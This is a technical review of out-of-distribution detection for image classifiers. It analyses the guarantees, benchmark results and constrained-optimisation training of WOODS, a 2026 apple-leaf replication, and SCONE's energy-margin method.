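The proposition covers two-class classifiers, while the experiments use 10 and 100 classes. It assumes that training finds the best network in the candidate set, with a small slack in the constraints, but gradient descent on a neural network doesn't guarantee this. It also assumes that some network reaches the lowest possible outlier loss with a rejection loss of exactly α and a classification loss within τ. Katz-Samuels and colleagues show that the second assumption holds when the detector and the classifier are linear functions with separate weights, and suggest that it extends to networks that share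 all but the last layer. The energy version of WOODS has no separate weights for detection, so neither case covers it.

The error terms are

ε_k = √(2 log(6/δ)/k) + 2R_k,

where R_k is the Rademacher complexity of the candidate set, a measure of how well its networks can fit noise. To compute it, one assigns +1 or −1 to each of k inputs at random and finds the network whose outputs agree best with these signs. R_k is the average, over many such draws, of the mean product of sign and output. It shrinks as k grows for simple sets, such as linear functions with bounded weights.

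For large networks, the margin may not shrink at any realistic sample size. Image networks can memorise random labels for tens of thousands of training images. If a set of networks can match every pattern of signs with outputs of ±1, its complexity R_k is 1 and ε_k exceeds 2. A sigmoid loss can never exceed 1, so the bound holds trivially with a margin this large. Katz-Samuels and colleagues make the guarantee conditional on complexities that fall fast enough as the sample grows, but do not compute them for their network. Even with a complexity of zero, 25,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.05 give ε_k = 0.02. At π = 0.1, the margin for outliers is then 0.4 times the unspecified constant c₁.

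### How many ID inputs a loss of 0.05 can reject

The proposition limits the mean sigmoid loss, but an operator cares about the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects. An ID input with positive energy has a rejection loss above one half. If a share a of ID inputs is rejected, these inputs alone contribute more than a/2 to the mean, so

false-rejection rate ≤ 2 × mean rejection loss.

With a mean loss of 0.05, the detector may reject up to 10% of ID inputs. It reaches this limit when a tenth of ID inputs lie just above the threshold and all others lie far below it. The detector may also meet the constraint without rejecting any ID inputs, for example when each has w·E = −2.94 and therefore a loss of 0.05.

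The training procedure widens the gap. It increases the penalty for breaking the constraint only when the mean loss exceeds α by more than a tolerance, which Katz-Samuels and colleagues set to 0.05. The mean loss can therefore stay at 0.10 without increasing the penalty, which raises the bound on the false-rejection rate to 20%, four times the nominal budget. This bound applies to the training data, so the rate on new inputs could be higher still. Katz-Samuels and colleagues show that the mean loss fell to within the tolerance of α during training, which confirms that the optimiser worked but establishes only the 20% limit.

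If a network could assign any energy to any input, the rejection loss σ(w·E(x)) could take any value between 0 and 1 at each x. It would play the same role as the rejection probability r(x) in the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The best solution would push the loss towards 0 or 1 almost everywhere, so the mean loss would nearly equal the false-rejection rate. A real network generalises between similar images, so many of them get intermediate losses.

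Katz-Samuels and colleagues also tested a variant, WOODS-alt, which computes the detection score g(x) with a small separate network of 300 hidden neurons attached to the classifier's last layer of features. It uses the hinge loss, max(1 + g(x), 0), which is at least 1 for every rejected ID input. The mean loss is therefore an upper bound on the false-rejection rate, and the same settings guarantee a rate of at most 10% on the training data instead of 20%. However, the two hinge losses for an input do not always add up to the same number, so the mixture identity fails and Proposition 3.1 does not apply, which leaves less theory to justify using wild data.

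### Results on CIFAR-100

The main experiments used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Katz-Samuels and colleagues used 25,000 of its training images as labelled ID data and mixed the other 25,000 with outliers to simulate wild data. The outliers came from five collections: house numbers (SVHN), textures, places (Places365) and two versions of the LSUN scene images. They trained a separate network for each collection, using its images as the outliers in the wild data, and tested the network on other images from the same collection. Each training step used 128 ID images and 128 wild images. At π = 0.1, about 13 of the wild images were outliers.

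In the WOODS experiments, outlier exposure and energy-regularised training used the same wild data as WOODS. Energy-regularised training, from Liu and colleagues, adds a penalty for low energy on outliers. The other methods in the table used only ID data. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of the nearest class, relative to the features' normal spread.

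| Method | Training data | Mean FPR95 | Mean AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | ID | 79.94% | 75.55% | 75.96% |
| Energy score | ID | 72.12% | 79.69% | 75.96% |
| Mahalanobis | ID | 59.63% | 82.03% | 75.96% |
| Outlier exposure | ID and wild | 18.89% | 95.09% | 71.65% |
| Energy-regularised | ID and wild | 19.72% | 95.19% | 73.46% |
| WOODS | ID and wild | 11.53% | 97.45% | 74.79% |
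| WOODS-alt | ID and wild | 7.80% | 97.43% | 75.22% |

These were the best results on this benchmark in 2022. The 48-point gap between WOODS and the Mahalanobis detector is mostly due to WOODS having trained on the right kind of outlier, even without labels. Outlier exposure had the same data, so it is the better comparison for judging the constraints. WOODS's outlier-acceptance rate was 7.4 points lower than outlier exposure's, and it lost 1.2 points of accuracy relative to the original classifier, while outlier exposure lost 4.3.

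Nearly 90% of the improvement over outlier exposure comes from two of the five collections. FPR95 fell from 60.24% to 37.90% on places and from 27.89% to 17.92% on textures. On the other three, outlier exposure already accepted fewer than 4% of outliers. Even the best method, WOODS-alt, accepted 29.58% of the places images, although it had trained on images of the same kind.

On CIFAR-10, an easier task, WOODS had a mean FPR95 of 3.77%, compared with 7.38% for outlier exposure. Its accuracy was 94.84%, the same as the original classifier's.

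### Outliers unlike those in the wild data

In a second set of experiments, the outliers in the wild data came from a collection of 300,000 random web images, while the test outliers came from the same five collections as before. Katz-Samuels and colleagues varied π from 0.05 to 1. The table gives FPR95 with CIFAR-100 as ID data, first for other images from the random collection and then averaged over the five unfamiliar collections.

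| Outlier share π | Random images: outlier exposure | Random images: WOODS | Unfamiliar: outlier exposure | Unfamiliar: energy-regularised | Unfamiliar: WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75.3% | 62.5% | 75.4% | 64.9% | 59.1% |
| 0.1 | 72.2% | 55.5% | 73.6% | 62.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.2 | 65.4% | 49.9% | 64.7% | 57.5% | 50.8% |
| 0.5 | 53.7% | 45.0% | 53.1% | 51.8% | 47.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 45.0% | 46.9% | 46.6% |

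WOODS has its largest advantage over outlier exposure when outliers are rare. At π = 0.1 its acceptance rate for unfamiliar outliers is 19 points lower, but at π = 1 it is slightly higher. This fits the explanation that the constraints help WOODS cope with ID images in the wild data. At π = 1 there are no such images, so outlier exposure is right to assume that all the wild data are outliers. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10, where the acceptance rates averaged over unfamiliar collections are 9.6% for WOODS and 17.9% for outlier exposure at π = 0.1, and about 5% for both at π = 1.

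Changing the outliers matters more than changing the method. At π = 0.1, the mean FPR95 of WOODS on the five collections rises from 11.5% to 54.3% when the wild data contain random images instead. On house numbers it rises from 0.5% to 71.7%. The Mahalanobis detector, which is fitted without outliers, accepts fewer house numbers than WOODS with random images (57.5% against 71.7%), as well as fewer textures (39.4% against 61.4%) and resized LSUN scenes (21.2% against 59.3%). WOODS does better on places and on the cropped LSUN scenes.

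Training on the wrong outliers was still better than using the original classifier's energy score, which accepted 72% of outliers on average. Katz-Samuels and colleagues expect WOODS to handle new kinds of outlier better than WOODS-alt, because the energy score already works to some extent before training, while the variant's separate network would start from chance. They say they saw this in some experiments but give no figures.

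### Clean validation data and a new threshold

WOODS needs no labelled outliers for training, but Katz-Samuels and colleagues used them for validation. They chose the values of two optimiser settings by testing several on ID images and clean outliers. In the main experiments, this validation set included about a fifth of each outlier collection, and its outliers were the same kind as those in the test. An operator with only wild data could not tune the settings this way. The λ for outlier exposure was also chosen using clean outliers, so the comparison between the methods is less affected than the absolute figures.

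An appendix proposes a substitute in which the operator holds out some ID and wild inputs, then chooses the network and threshold that accept the fewest wild inputs while rejecting at most a share α of the ID inputs. Blanchard and colleagues' theorem covers this choice well because the operator compares only a few networks and their thresholds, which form a set of low complexity. The difficulty is again the small outlier share. With 10,000 wild inputs at π = 0.1, sampling error alone amounts to about three percentage points of outlier acceptance. Comparing the networks on the same inputs removes some of this noise. Katz-Samuels and colleagues report no benchmark results with this procedure.

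A more basic problem is that FPR95 does not use the threshold from training. WOODS learns a detector with its threshold at zero energy, and its constraint limits false rejections at that threshold. To compute FPR95, the evaluator picks a new threshold that rejects 5% of the ID test inputs, so the 5% budget is met whatever the network learned.

Suppose that ID energies follow N(−1.645, 1) and outlier energies follow N(0.355, 1), which is the earlier bell-curve example moved to the left. With a threshold of zero, the detector rejects 5% of ID inputs and accepts 36% of outliers. If training had lowered every energy by another 2, the detector would reject almost no ID inputs and accept 95% of outliers. FPR95 would still be 36%, and AUROC would also stay the same.

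The benchmark therefore shows that WOODS learns to rank inputs well. Katz-Samuels and colleagues do not report either error rate at a threshold of zero, so their results do not show whether the trained detector keeps to its budget. In a later experiment by Bai and colleagues, a network trained with WOODS gave ID images energies of around −5, so the threshold that accepts 95% of them may be some distance from zero. An operator can reset the threshold with a fresh ID sample, as the evaluators did, but then the training constraint mainly shapes the ranking.

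### Whether a classifier can recognise outliers at all

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to deriving detectors from classifiers at all. A network trained to tell cars from trucks learns the features that separate the two. If a dog shares some of the truck features, the network may classify it as a truck with high confidence, since nothing in its training required it to learn what dogs look like. Scores based on the class outputs measure the network's uncertainty about the label, not whether the input comes from another distribution.

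A classifier's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an input is an outlier. Many images in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, show objects from several classes, so the classifier is rightly unsure about them although they are ID. When Li and colleagues used the scores to separate these images from outliers, the AUROC was only about 60%. Classifiers are also often confident about outliers. Across 14 ImageNet models, scores based on the class outputs, including the energy score, had an average FPR95 above 60%.

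These experiments use classifiers trained on ID data alone. WOODS instead trains the network directly to give high energy to wild inputs and low energy to ID inputs. The best solution ranks inputs by how much more common they are in the wild data than in the ID data, regardless of how ambiguous their class is. Training also adjusts the whole network, so it can learn features that classification did not need. On house numbers, the energy score of the original CIFAR-100 classifier had an FPR95 of 85.82%, and WOODS, which also thresholds the energy, reduced it to 0.52%.

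Outlier exposure answers the objection less fully. Its ideal solution also depends on how common an input is in the wild data, but combines this with how ambiguous the input's class is. In the example above with λ = 0.5, an ID image that is equally likely to belong to either of two classes gets a largest class probability of about 35%. An image with an obvious class gets the same value only if it is about 30 times as common among outliers as among ID inputs. A detector that thresholds this probability would treat the two images alike.

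The objection stands for outliers that are absent from the wild data. Li and colleagues trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with an added "outlier" class of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the ID classes. They conclude that an outlier class works only if its examples represent the outliers that will occur in use, and consider this unrealistic in many cases. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), the AUROC of outlier exposure with CIFAR-100 as ID data likewise ranged from 99.98% on LSUN scenes to 75.50% on CIFAR-10 images, which are similar photographs of other classes. Wild data are probably the best available source of representative outliers, since they are collected where the detector will be used. They remain representative only while the outliers there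 stay the same, and the rise from 0.5% to 71.7% on house numbers shows how much performance can depend on this.

Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure made a CIFAR-10 classifier over 10% less accurate on images of known classes whose appearance had changed, for example through noise. The bound τ does not prevent this, because it applies only to the loss on ordinary ID data. WOODS did not reduce accuracy on such images when the wild data contained only ID images and outliers. Bai and colleagues measured an accuracy of 76.44% on noisy CIFAR-10 images, compared with 75.05% for the original classifier. Accuracy falls when the wild data also includes the noisy images, because the objective then trains the network to reject them.

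## Solving the constrained problem: the augmented Lagrangian and a 2026 replication on apple leaves

Gradient descent lowers a single number, the loss, and has no built-in way to keep another number below a limit. To train a network on the WOODS problem, Katz-Samuels and colleagues therefore had to turn the error budget α and the classification bound τ into terms of the loss. If this conversion is done poorly, training can become unstable or produce the wrong detector.

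### Weights, multipliers and penalties

The simplest conversion puts a price λ on false rejections. If a is the false-rejection rate and b the outlier-acceptance rate, the loss is

b + λ(a − α).

In the example with two bell curves, a budget of 5% corresponds to a Lagrange multiplier of 3.6, which is also the cut-off on the likelihood ratio. If wild data with 10% outliers replace the labelled outliers, the correct multiplier is 1.26, and small errors in it have large effects. At 1.0 the best detector rejects 16% of ID inputs, and at 0.9 it rejects everything. An engineer who fixes the multiplier in advance has to guess it or find it by trial and error.

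The multiplier λ is a weight on the constraint that the algorithm adjusts during training. After each round, the algorithm adds a small multiple of a − α to λ, so λ rises while the detector exceeds the budget and falls, though never below zero, while the detector stays within it. In the bell-curve example, λ settles at the right value without anyone having to know it in advance.

This can fail when the available detectors are limited. Suppose α is 0.05 and there are only three detectors. The last three columns give the loss at λ = 2, first with the multiplier alone and then with an added quadratic penalty of weight β.

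| Detector | False-rejection rate | Outlier-acceptance rate | Multiplier alone | β = 5 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.91 |

B is the right answer, since C exceeds the budget and A accepts more outliers. But no value of λ alone selects B, whether λ is fixed or updated during training, because B has a lower loss than A only if λ is below 1 and a lower loss than C only if λ is above 3.33. C has the lowest loss when λ is below 2.75, and A has the lowest when λ is above 2.75. The multiplier therefore moves up and down around 2.75, and training alternates between A, which rejects nothing, and C, which rejects four times as many in-distribution inputs as the budget allows.

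On a plot of the ROC curve, B lies below the straight line from A to C, so the curve has a dent there. The best possible curve has no dents, but a curve built from a limited set of candidates can have them.

The augmented Lagrangian method fills the dent with a quadratic penalty. Let u = a − α be the amount by which the detector exceeds the budget. The constraint then adds to the loss

λu + (β/2)u² if βu + λ ≥ 0, and −λ²/(2β) otherwise.

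The first expression is a parabola with its lowest point at u = −λ/β. The second keeps the term at that lowest value for detectors further inside the budget, so rejecting even fewer inputs does not lower it further. With β = 50, the term raises C's loss to 0.91 and lowers A's by only 0.04, so B has the lowest loss. With β = 5, the penalty is too weak and C still has the lowest loss. Adjusting λ would not help, because B can have the lowest loss only if β is at least about 23.

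A strong enough penalty would select B even without a multiplier. But with a continuous range of detectors, a penalty alone always allows some excess, because the parabola is flat at the budget and a small violation adds almost nothing to the loss. For the bell curves, β = 50 without a multiplier gives a false-rejection rate of 9% instead of 5%. Getting within 0.1 percentage points of the budget would require a β of about 3,600. Such a steep penalty makes the problem ill-conditioned, so training steps small enough for the penalty are too small to make progress on anything else. A multiplier of 3.6 removes the excess at any β.

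### The WOODS training loop

Katz-Samuels and colleagues give each of the two constraints its own multiplier and its own penalty weight: λ₁ and β₁ for false rejections, λ₂ and β₂ for classification. Each training step draws a batch of ID images and a batch of wild images, and moves the network's weights to lower the sum of

- the mean acceptance loss on the wild batch,
- the augmented Lagrangian term for u₁ = mean rejection loss on the ID batch − α,
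- the augmented Lagrangian term for u₂ = mean classification loss on the ID batch − τ.

After each epoch (one pass through the data), the algorithm measures both constraints on all ID training images and updates the multipliers. If a constraint is violated, its multiplier λ increases by the violation times a step size called the dual learning rate. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tried rates of 0.1, 1 and 2. For the multiplier update, their printed algorithm shows the gradient with respect to the network's weights, but the method they describe requires the gradient with respect to the multipliers.

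The algorithm then raises the penalty weight β of any constraint violated by more than a tolerance of 0.05, multiplying it by 1.1 or 1.5, depending on the setting. Suppose the budget is 0.05 and the dual learning rate is 1. After an epoch with a mean rejection loss of 0.08, λ₁ increases by 0.03 and β₁ stays the same. After an epoch with a loss of 0.12, λ₁ increases by 0.07 and β₁ also increases. The algorithm never lowers β, so eight such epochs at a factor of 1.5 make it about 26 times as large.

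This rule raises the penalty even if the violation is shrinking. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024) uses the augmented Lagrangian for a different problem and raises the penalty only if the violation has not fallen below a set fraction of its previous value. Under that rule, a network steadily approaching the budget would keep the same penalty.

Computing the penalty on batches also changes the problem, because the penalty curves upwards and so its average over many batches is at least as large as its value at their average loss. Suppose the mean rejection loss over all ID images is 0.05, which makes the true penalty term zero. If half the batches have a mean of 0.03 and the other half 0.07, then with λ = 2 and β = 50 the penalty terms are −0.03 and 0.05, which average 0.01. A single batch can give too low a value, but on average training minimises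 an upper bound on the intended loss.

The excess is roughly β/2 times the variance of the batch means, so it grows with β. If nearly all ID images have losses close to 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.05, the excess at β = 50 is small, about 0.009 for batches of 128 and 0.037 for batches of 32. Training can reduce it by giving many images intermediate losses instead of losses near 0 or 1.

### A replication on apple leaves

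Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested WOODS outside the standard image collections. The classifier sorts photographs of apple leaves into five classes, one for healthy leaves and four for diseases. Shah trained it on 8,527 labelled leaf images and formed the wild data by mixing another 1,505 unlabelled leaf images with 1,600 photographs of unrelated objects from ImageNet-O, a collection of images that standard ImageNet classifiers label confidently but wrongly. The outlier share π was therefore about one half, much higher than in the main WOODS experiments, which should make the task easier. The test outliers were images of cars, textures and flowers, none of them from ImageNet-O.

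The first attempts failed. With a dual learning rate of 0.1 and a budget of 0.05, β₁ grew to more than 20, validation accuracy fell by 20%, and the energies of ID images rose from −8 towards 0. Shah stabilised training by lowering the dual learning rate to 0.001, raising the budget to 0.1 and capping β at 5. The table compares the stabilised version with other methods on FPR95 and balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across the five classes.

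| Method | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | none | 100.0% | 94.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Independent class outputs | none | 90.4% | 66.0% | 74.5% | 94.2% |
| Outlier exposure | clean | 55.1% | 27.6% | 84.7% | 93.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | clean | 30.6% | 23.1% | 21.2% | 92.3% |
| Added outlier class | clean | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 94.4% |
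| WOODS | wild mixture | 85.8% | 59.7% | 84.7% | 91.6% |

Energy fine-tuning, the energy-regularised training of Liu and colleagues, accepted far fewer outliers than WOODS, but it trained on the 1,600 outliers without any leaves mixed in. The comparison therefore combines the effect of clean outliers with the effect of the method. WOODS improved on the softmax baseline, but on flowers it did worse than a network with independent class outputs trained without outliers. That network estimates separately for each class whether an image belongs to it.

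The network with an added outlier class made almost no errors. Shah leaves it out of the comparison because it has labelled outliers from the start, but outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same labelled outliers. The network's result suggests that telling apple leaves from other photographs is easy for a network trained directly on that task, even when the other photographs are of a new kind. The wild mixture contained the same 1,600 outliers, so a lack of suitable data probably does not explain WOODS's weak result.

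### Why training failed

Shah attributes the failure to the dual learning rate, arguing that λ overshot at every violation, β₁ grew in every epoch, and the wild-data loss came to dominate the objective. The formula does not support the claim about the wild-data loss, because that loss always has a weight of 1, while β₁ multiplies the squared excess of the rejection loss on ID images. The combined weight on that rejection loss is λ₁ + β₁u₁. If β₁ is 20 and the mean rejection loss is 0.5, this weight is at least 9, so a large β₁ should push ID energies down, away from the threshold at zero.

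Some rise in the energies was to be expected, because an ID image with an energy of −8 is far inside the budget. With a slope of 1, an energy of −3 is enough for a loss below 0.05. But energies close to zero would violate the constraint, and the large penalty should have pushed them back down.

The reversed signs in the printed WOODS formula could explain this. Shah writes the objective with a general loss and refers readers to Katz-Samuels and colleagues for the derivation. If the code followed the printed formula with a positive slope, an ID image with an energy of −8 would have a rejection loss of 0.9997 instead of 0.0003. The constraint would be violated from the first epoch, β₁ would keep growing, and the penalty would push ID energies up, as Shah observed. However, the repaired detector ranks outliers better than the original classifier's energy score, and reversed signs should have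 made the ranking worse. But the slope is learned, so training could have made it negative and undone the mistake. Checking Shah's published code could settle the question.

Noise in the penalty may also have contributed. With Shah's standard batch of 32 images and a false-rejection rate of 5%, the rejected share varies by about four percentage points from batch to batch. At β₁ = 20, this changes the weight on the rejection loss by about 0.8, almost as much as the weight on the wild-data loss. These swings could damage the features the classifier needs, but they would not explain why the energies rose.

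An overshooting multiplier is harder to reconcile with the algorithm. If Shah updated the multiplier λ₁ once per epoch, as WOODS does, a rate of 0.1 could add at most 0.095 to it each time. That was also the lowest rate Katz-Samuels and colleagues tried.

The repair may have removed most of the constraint. At a rate of 0.001 with one update per epoch, λ₁ can increase by only about 0.02 over the 25 epochs in Shah's standard configuration. If λ₁ started near zero, only a quadratic penalty with a weight of at most 5 remained to enforce the constraint. In the bell-curve example, when half of the wild data are outliers and the budget is 10%, such a penalty produces a detector that rejects 25% of ID inputs. Shah does not report how many leaves the trained detector rejects at its own threshold, and FPR95 does not depend on that threshold.

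This is one preprint by an independent researcher, who ran the experiments on a single Apple M2 processor with small parameter searches and reports no error bars. The paper also gives two different AUROC values for the softmax baseline on flowers, 0.58 in the text and 0.415 in the table. The results are reasonable evidence that WOODS is sensitive to its settings. They do not establish Shah's stronger conclusion that a cap on β is necessary for data sets of moderate size, because the repair changed three settings without testing them separately.

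### True error counts for the multiplier

This kind of instability is a known problem. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, concedes that solvers may oscillate or diverge when they estimate non-convex constraints from mini-batches. It also accepts that a penalty may be suitable when an engineer only wants to discourage a quantity. An operator could therefore reasonably use a fixed weight if 5% is a rough guide, but not if they have promised users a 5% limit.

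*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) describes the multiplier method as a game in which one player chooses the model to minimise the loss and the other chooses the multipliers to maximise it. Only the first player needs gradients, so the second can measure how far each constraint is violated using the actual count of errors, while the first uses a smooth surrogate.

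Updating the multiplier from the actual number of rejected ID images would address a weakness of WOODS. In WOODS, a mean rejection loss of 0.05 leaves the multiplier unchanged, even though the detector may be rejecting anywhere from none to 10% of ID images. With actual counts, the algorithm would raise the multiplier if the detector rejected 10% of ID images and lower it if the detector rejected none, and lowering it would leave more room to catch outliers.

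The proof by Cotter and colleagues requires a surrogate that is never smaller than the error count. Twice the sigmoid and the hinge loss of WOODS-alt both meet this requirement, but the sigmoid itself does not. The proof also covers a mixture of models rather than a single model, where the system draws one model at random for each input and uses its decision.

In the three-detector example, the best mixture uses A for 75% of inputs and C for 25%. It rejects 5% of ID inputs on average and accepts 46.25% of outliers, compared with 55% for B. The plain multiplier method alternates between A and C and reaches the same proportions, so an engineer can save the models during training and choose the mixture afterwards. Cotter and colleagues do this with a linear program and show that the best mixture needs at most one more model than there are constraints, so WOODS would need at most three networks.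 Because the mixture chooses a model at random, the same image may receive different decisions.

They tested the approach on census data, with linear models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In each of four groups, the model had to identify a share of high earners at least 95% as large as the share it identified overall. Limits like this on the proportion of inputs that receive a certain decision are called rate constraints, a term explained in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018). An error budget is also a rate constraint.

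| Training method | Test error | Women, training | Women, test | Black people, training | Black people, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| Surrogate for both players | 15.5% | 104% | 106% | 105% | 111% |
| True counts for the multipliers | 14.2% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

The hinge surrogate overestimated the violations, so using it for both players made the model stricter than necessary and lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points. With true counts, the mixture met the constraints exactly on the training data without increasing the error, but narrowly missed them on new data.

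### When a single network is enough

In the three-detector example, the best feasible detector accepts 55% of outliers, while the lowest loss at the best multiplier is 0.4625. The difference of 0.0875 is the duality gap, which arises because no single detector behaves like the mixture of A and C. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) showed in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* that this gap can be small for neural networks even though their training problem is not convex.

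If inputs vary continuously, a sufficiently flexible detector can remove the dent in the curve without random draws. It could divide all possible inputs into two regions, the first containing three quarters of ID inputs and three quarters of outliers, and apply A's decisions in the first region and C's in the second. If the regions are also representative of the errors that A and C make, this detector has the same error rates as the mixture and always makes the same decision for the same image.

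A real network can only approximate such a detector. Chamon and colleagues bound the difference between the best feasible loss and the value found through the multipliers, using only samples, by

(1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ).

ν measures how closely a single network can imitate mixtures of networks, M measures how quickly the losses change with the network's outputs, and ζ is the sampling error. Δ is the size of the multipliers, which is larger for stricter constraints. In the bell-curve example, tightening the budget from 10% to 1% raises the multiplier from 1.8 to 14.2, which would make the bound more than five times as loose. A larger network reduces ν but tends to increase ζ, and for large image networks ζ has the same problem as the sampling margins in the WOODS guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm has found the best multipliers and the network that minimises the resulting loss.

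In *AL-CoLe*, Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) use the augmented Lagrangian to remove the term for ν. They prove that, under mild conditions, it has no duality gap even for non-convex models, just as a large enough β makes B the best choice in the three-detector example. They also show that the final model approaches the best feasible one, so earlier models don't need to be averaged or sampled at random. This holds only if successive rounds of training come ever closer to the lowest possible loss for the current multipliers and penalties. WOODS instead runs one epoch of gradient steps between updates, and nobody can verify that a neural network has reached its lowest loss.

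Their experiment used COMPAS, a data set on reoffending, and required predictions to change little when a person's gender or race is changed. The multipliers oscillated with the plain Lagrangian and moved more smoothly with the augmented one. The augmented method's final model was also slightly more accurate and satisfied the constraints better, though a random draw from the plain method's saved models performed about as well. The experiment supports the theory, but one small data set is weak evidence about image networks. Boero and colleagues also increased the penalty at regular intervals, whereas Shah capped it. Too low a cap may leave the wrong detector ranked first, as β = 5 does in the example, and too high a penalty can make gradient descent unstable.

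### Training without multipliers

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) includes the switching subgradient method, which needs neither multipliers nor penalties. Before each step, the method estimates the constraint on a sample. If the violation is within a tolerance, it takes a step that lowers the objective, and otherwise a step that lowers the violation. For a detector, the steps would reduce the acceptance of wild data while false rejections are within the budget, and reduce false rejections when they are not. There is no penalty to grow too large, but the engineer still has to choose the tolerances and step sizes. The estimates are also noisy. If the true false-rejection rate is 5%, about one in five samples of 128 ID images will have a rate above 7%, so with a strict tolerance the method would often take the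 wrong kind of step. The method returns a model drawn at random from those saved during training, so an operator would need to check that model against the budget.

Solvers for constraints that must hold exactly transfer less easily. *Projected Stochastic Momentum Methods for Nonlinear Equality-Constrained Optimization for Machine Learning* (2026) addresses such constraints, for example physical equations at given points, and tests its methods on problems from physics and chemical engineering. An error budget is an upper limit, and a detector forced to use all of it would again reject in-distribution inputs unnecessarily when outliers are easy to separate.

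## SCONE, 2023: when the wild data also contain known classes that look different

WOODS assumes that every wild input is either ID or an outlier. But a car classifier trained on sunny photographs will also receive pictures of cars in snow, which show a known class but don't follow the ID distribution. Researchers call this covariate shift. Semantic shift means classes the model has never seen, such as a deer on the road. The classifier should label the snowy car, and the detector should reject only the deer. Bai and colleagues designed SCONE ("Semantic and Covariate Out-of-distribution LearNing via Energy Margins") for wild data that contain both kinds of shift.

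Let π_c be the share of shifted inputs in the wild data and π_s the share of outliers. The density of wild data is then

w(x) = (1 − π_c − π_s)·p(x) + π_c·p_c(x) + π_s·q(x),

where p_c is the density of shifted inputs. A detector that rejects a share a of ID inputs, and accepts a share c of shifted inputs and a share b of outliers, accepts

A = (1 − π_c − π_s)(1 − a) + π_c·c + π_s·b

of the wild data. WOODS minimises A, so it tries to lower c as well as b. In the main SCONE experiments π_c is 0.5 and π_s is 0.1, so rejecting one more percentage point of shifted inputs lowers A five times as much as rejecting one more point of outliers. The error budget offers no protection, because it covers only ID inputs.

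When half of the wild data were noisy CIFAR-10 images, WOODS also labelled only 52.76% of such images correctly, far fewer than the original classifier. Gradient descent on the energy tends to change the class probabilities. A step that raises the energy lowers each output in proportion to its class probability. If two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the step lowers the larger output nine times as much, which brings the two probabilities closer together. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about energy-regularised training.

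### The energy margin

SCONE keeps the objective and the classification bound of WOODS but tightens the constraint on ID inputs:

minimise the share of wild data with energy ≤ 0,

subject to share of ID inputs with energy ≥ η being at most α, and classification error ≤ τ.

The margin η is zero or negative. At η = 0 the first constraint is the ordinary error budget, so WOODS is a special case of SCONE. At η = −10 and α = 0.05, 95% of ID inputs must have energies below −10, although the detector still rejects only inputs with energies above zero.

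This moves the zero-energy boundary away from the ID data. If a network responds smoothly to its input, its energy cannot rise from −10 to above zero over a short distance, so shifted images that resemble ID images stay on the accepted side. The objective still pushes their energy up, but the constraint takes priority.

For training, Bai and colleagues replace the error counts with sigmoid losses, as in WOODS, and an ID input's loss becomes σ(w·(E(x) − η)). The shape of the sigmoid probably also helps. With a slope w of 1, the gradient of a wild image's loss with respect to its energy has a magnitude of 0.25 at an energy of 0, 0.10 at −2, and less than 0.0001 at −10. The objective therefore hardly affects shifted images once their energies have fallen to −10 along with those of the ID images.

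### What Proposition 3.1 proves

Bai and colleagues support the margin with a proposition about two classes and a fixed set of features. The network learns one number g(x), the difference between the two class outputs, and sets the outputs to g/2 and −g/2. The proposition assumes that

- every shifted input lies within a distance δ of an ID input of the same class,
- g changes by at most L per unit of distance,
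- α and τ are zero, so every ID input has the correct label and an energy below η.

If η < −log 2 − Lδ/2, then the network labels every shifted input correctly and the detector accepts it.

The proof starts from the energy, −log(exp(g/2) + exp(−g/2)). The sum in brackets is at most 2·exp(|g|/2), so an energy below η implies |g| > −2η − 2 log 2. Moving from an ID input to its shifted neighbour changes g by at most Lδ. If −2η − 2 log 2 is larger than Lδ, which is the stated condition, g keeps its sign and the label stays the same. With L = 4 and δ = 0.5, for example, η has to be below −1.69. At η = −2, |g| is above 2.61 for every ID input and above 0.61 for every shifted input.

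The part about detection is vacuous. The sum exp(g/2) + exp(−g/2) is never less than 2, so the energy never exceeds −log 2, or about −0.69. Every input therefore has negative energy, and the detector accepts all outliers along with all shifted inputs. The appendix mistakenly omits a term of Lδ/2, for the distance to the ID neighbour, when it bounds the energy of a shifted input by η + log 2. With this term the bound is still below zero, so the conclusion holds.

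With two independent outputs, the detector could reject inputs, but the classification part of the result would fail. For example, outputs of 10.1 and 10 give an energy of −10.7 but differ by only 0.1. A weaker detection result still holds. If each output changes by at most Lδ between neighbours, so does the energy, and setting η ≤ −Lδ ensures that the detector accepts the shifted inputs. However, it also accepts any outlier that is equally close to an ID input.

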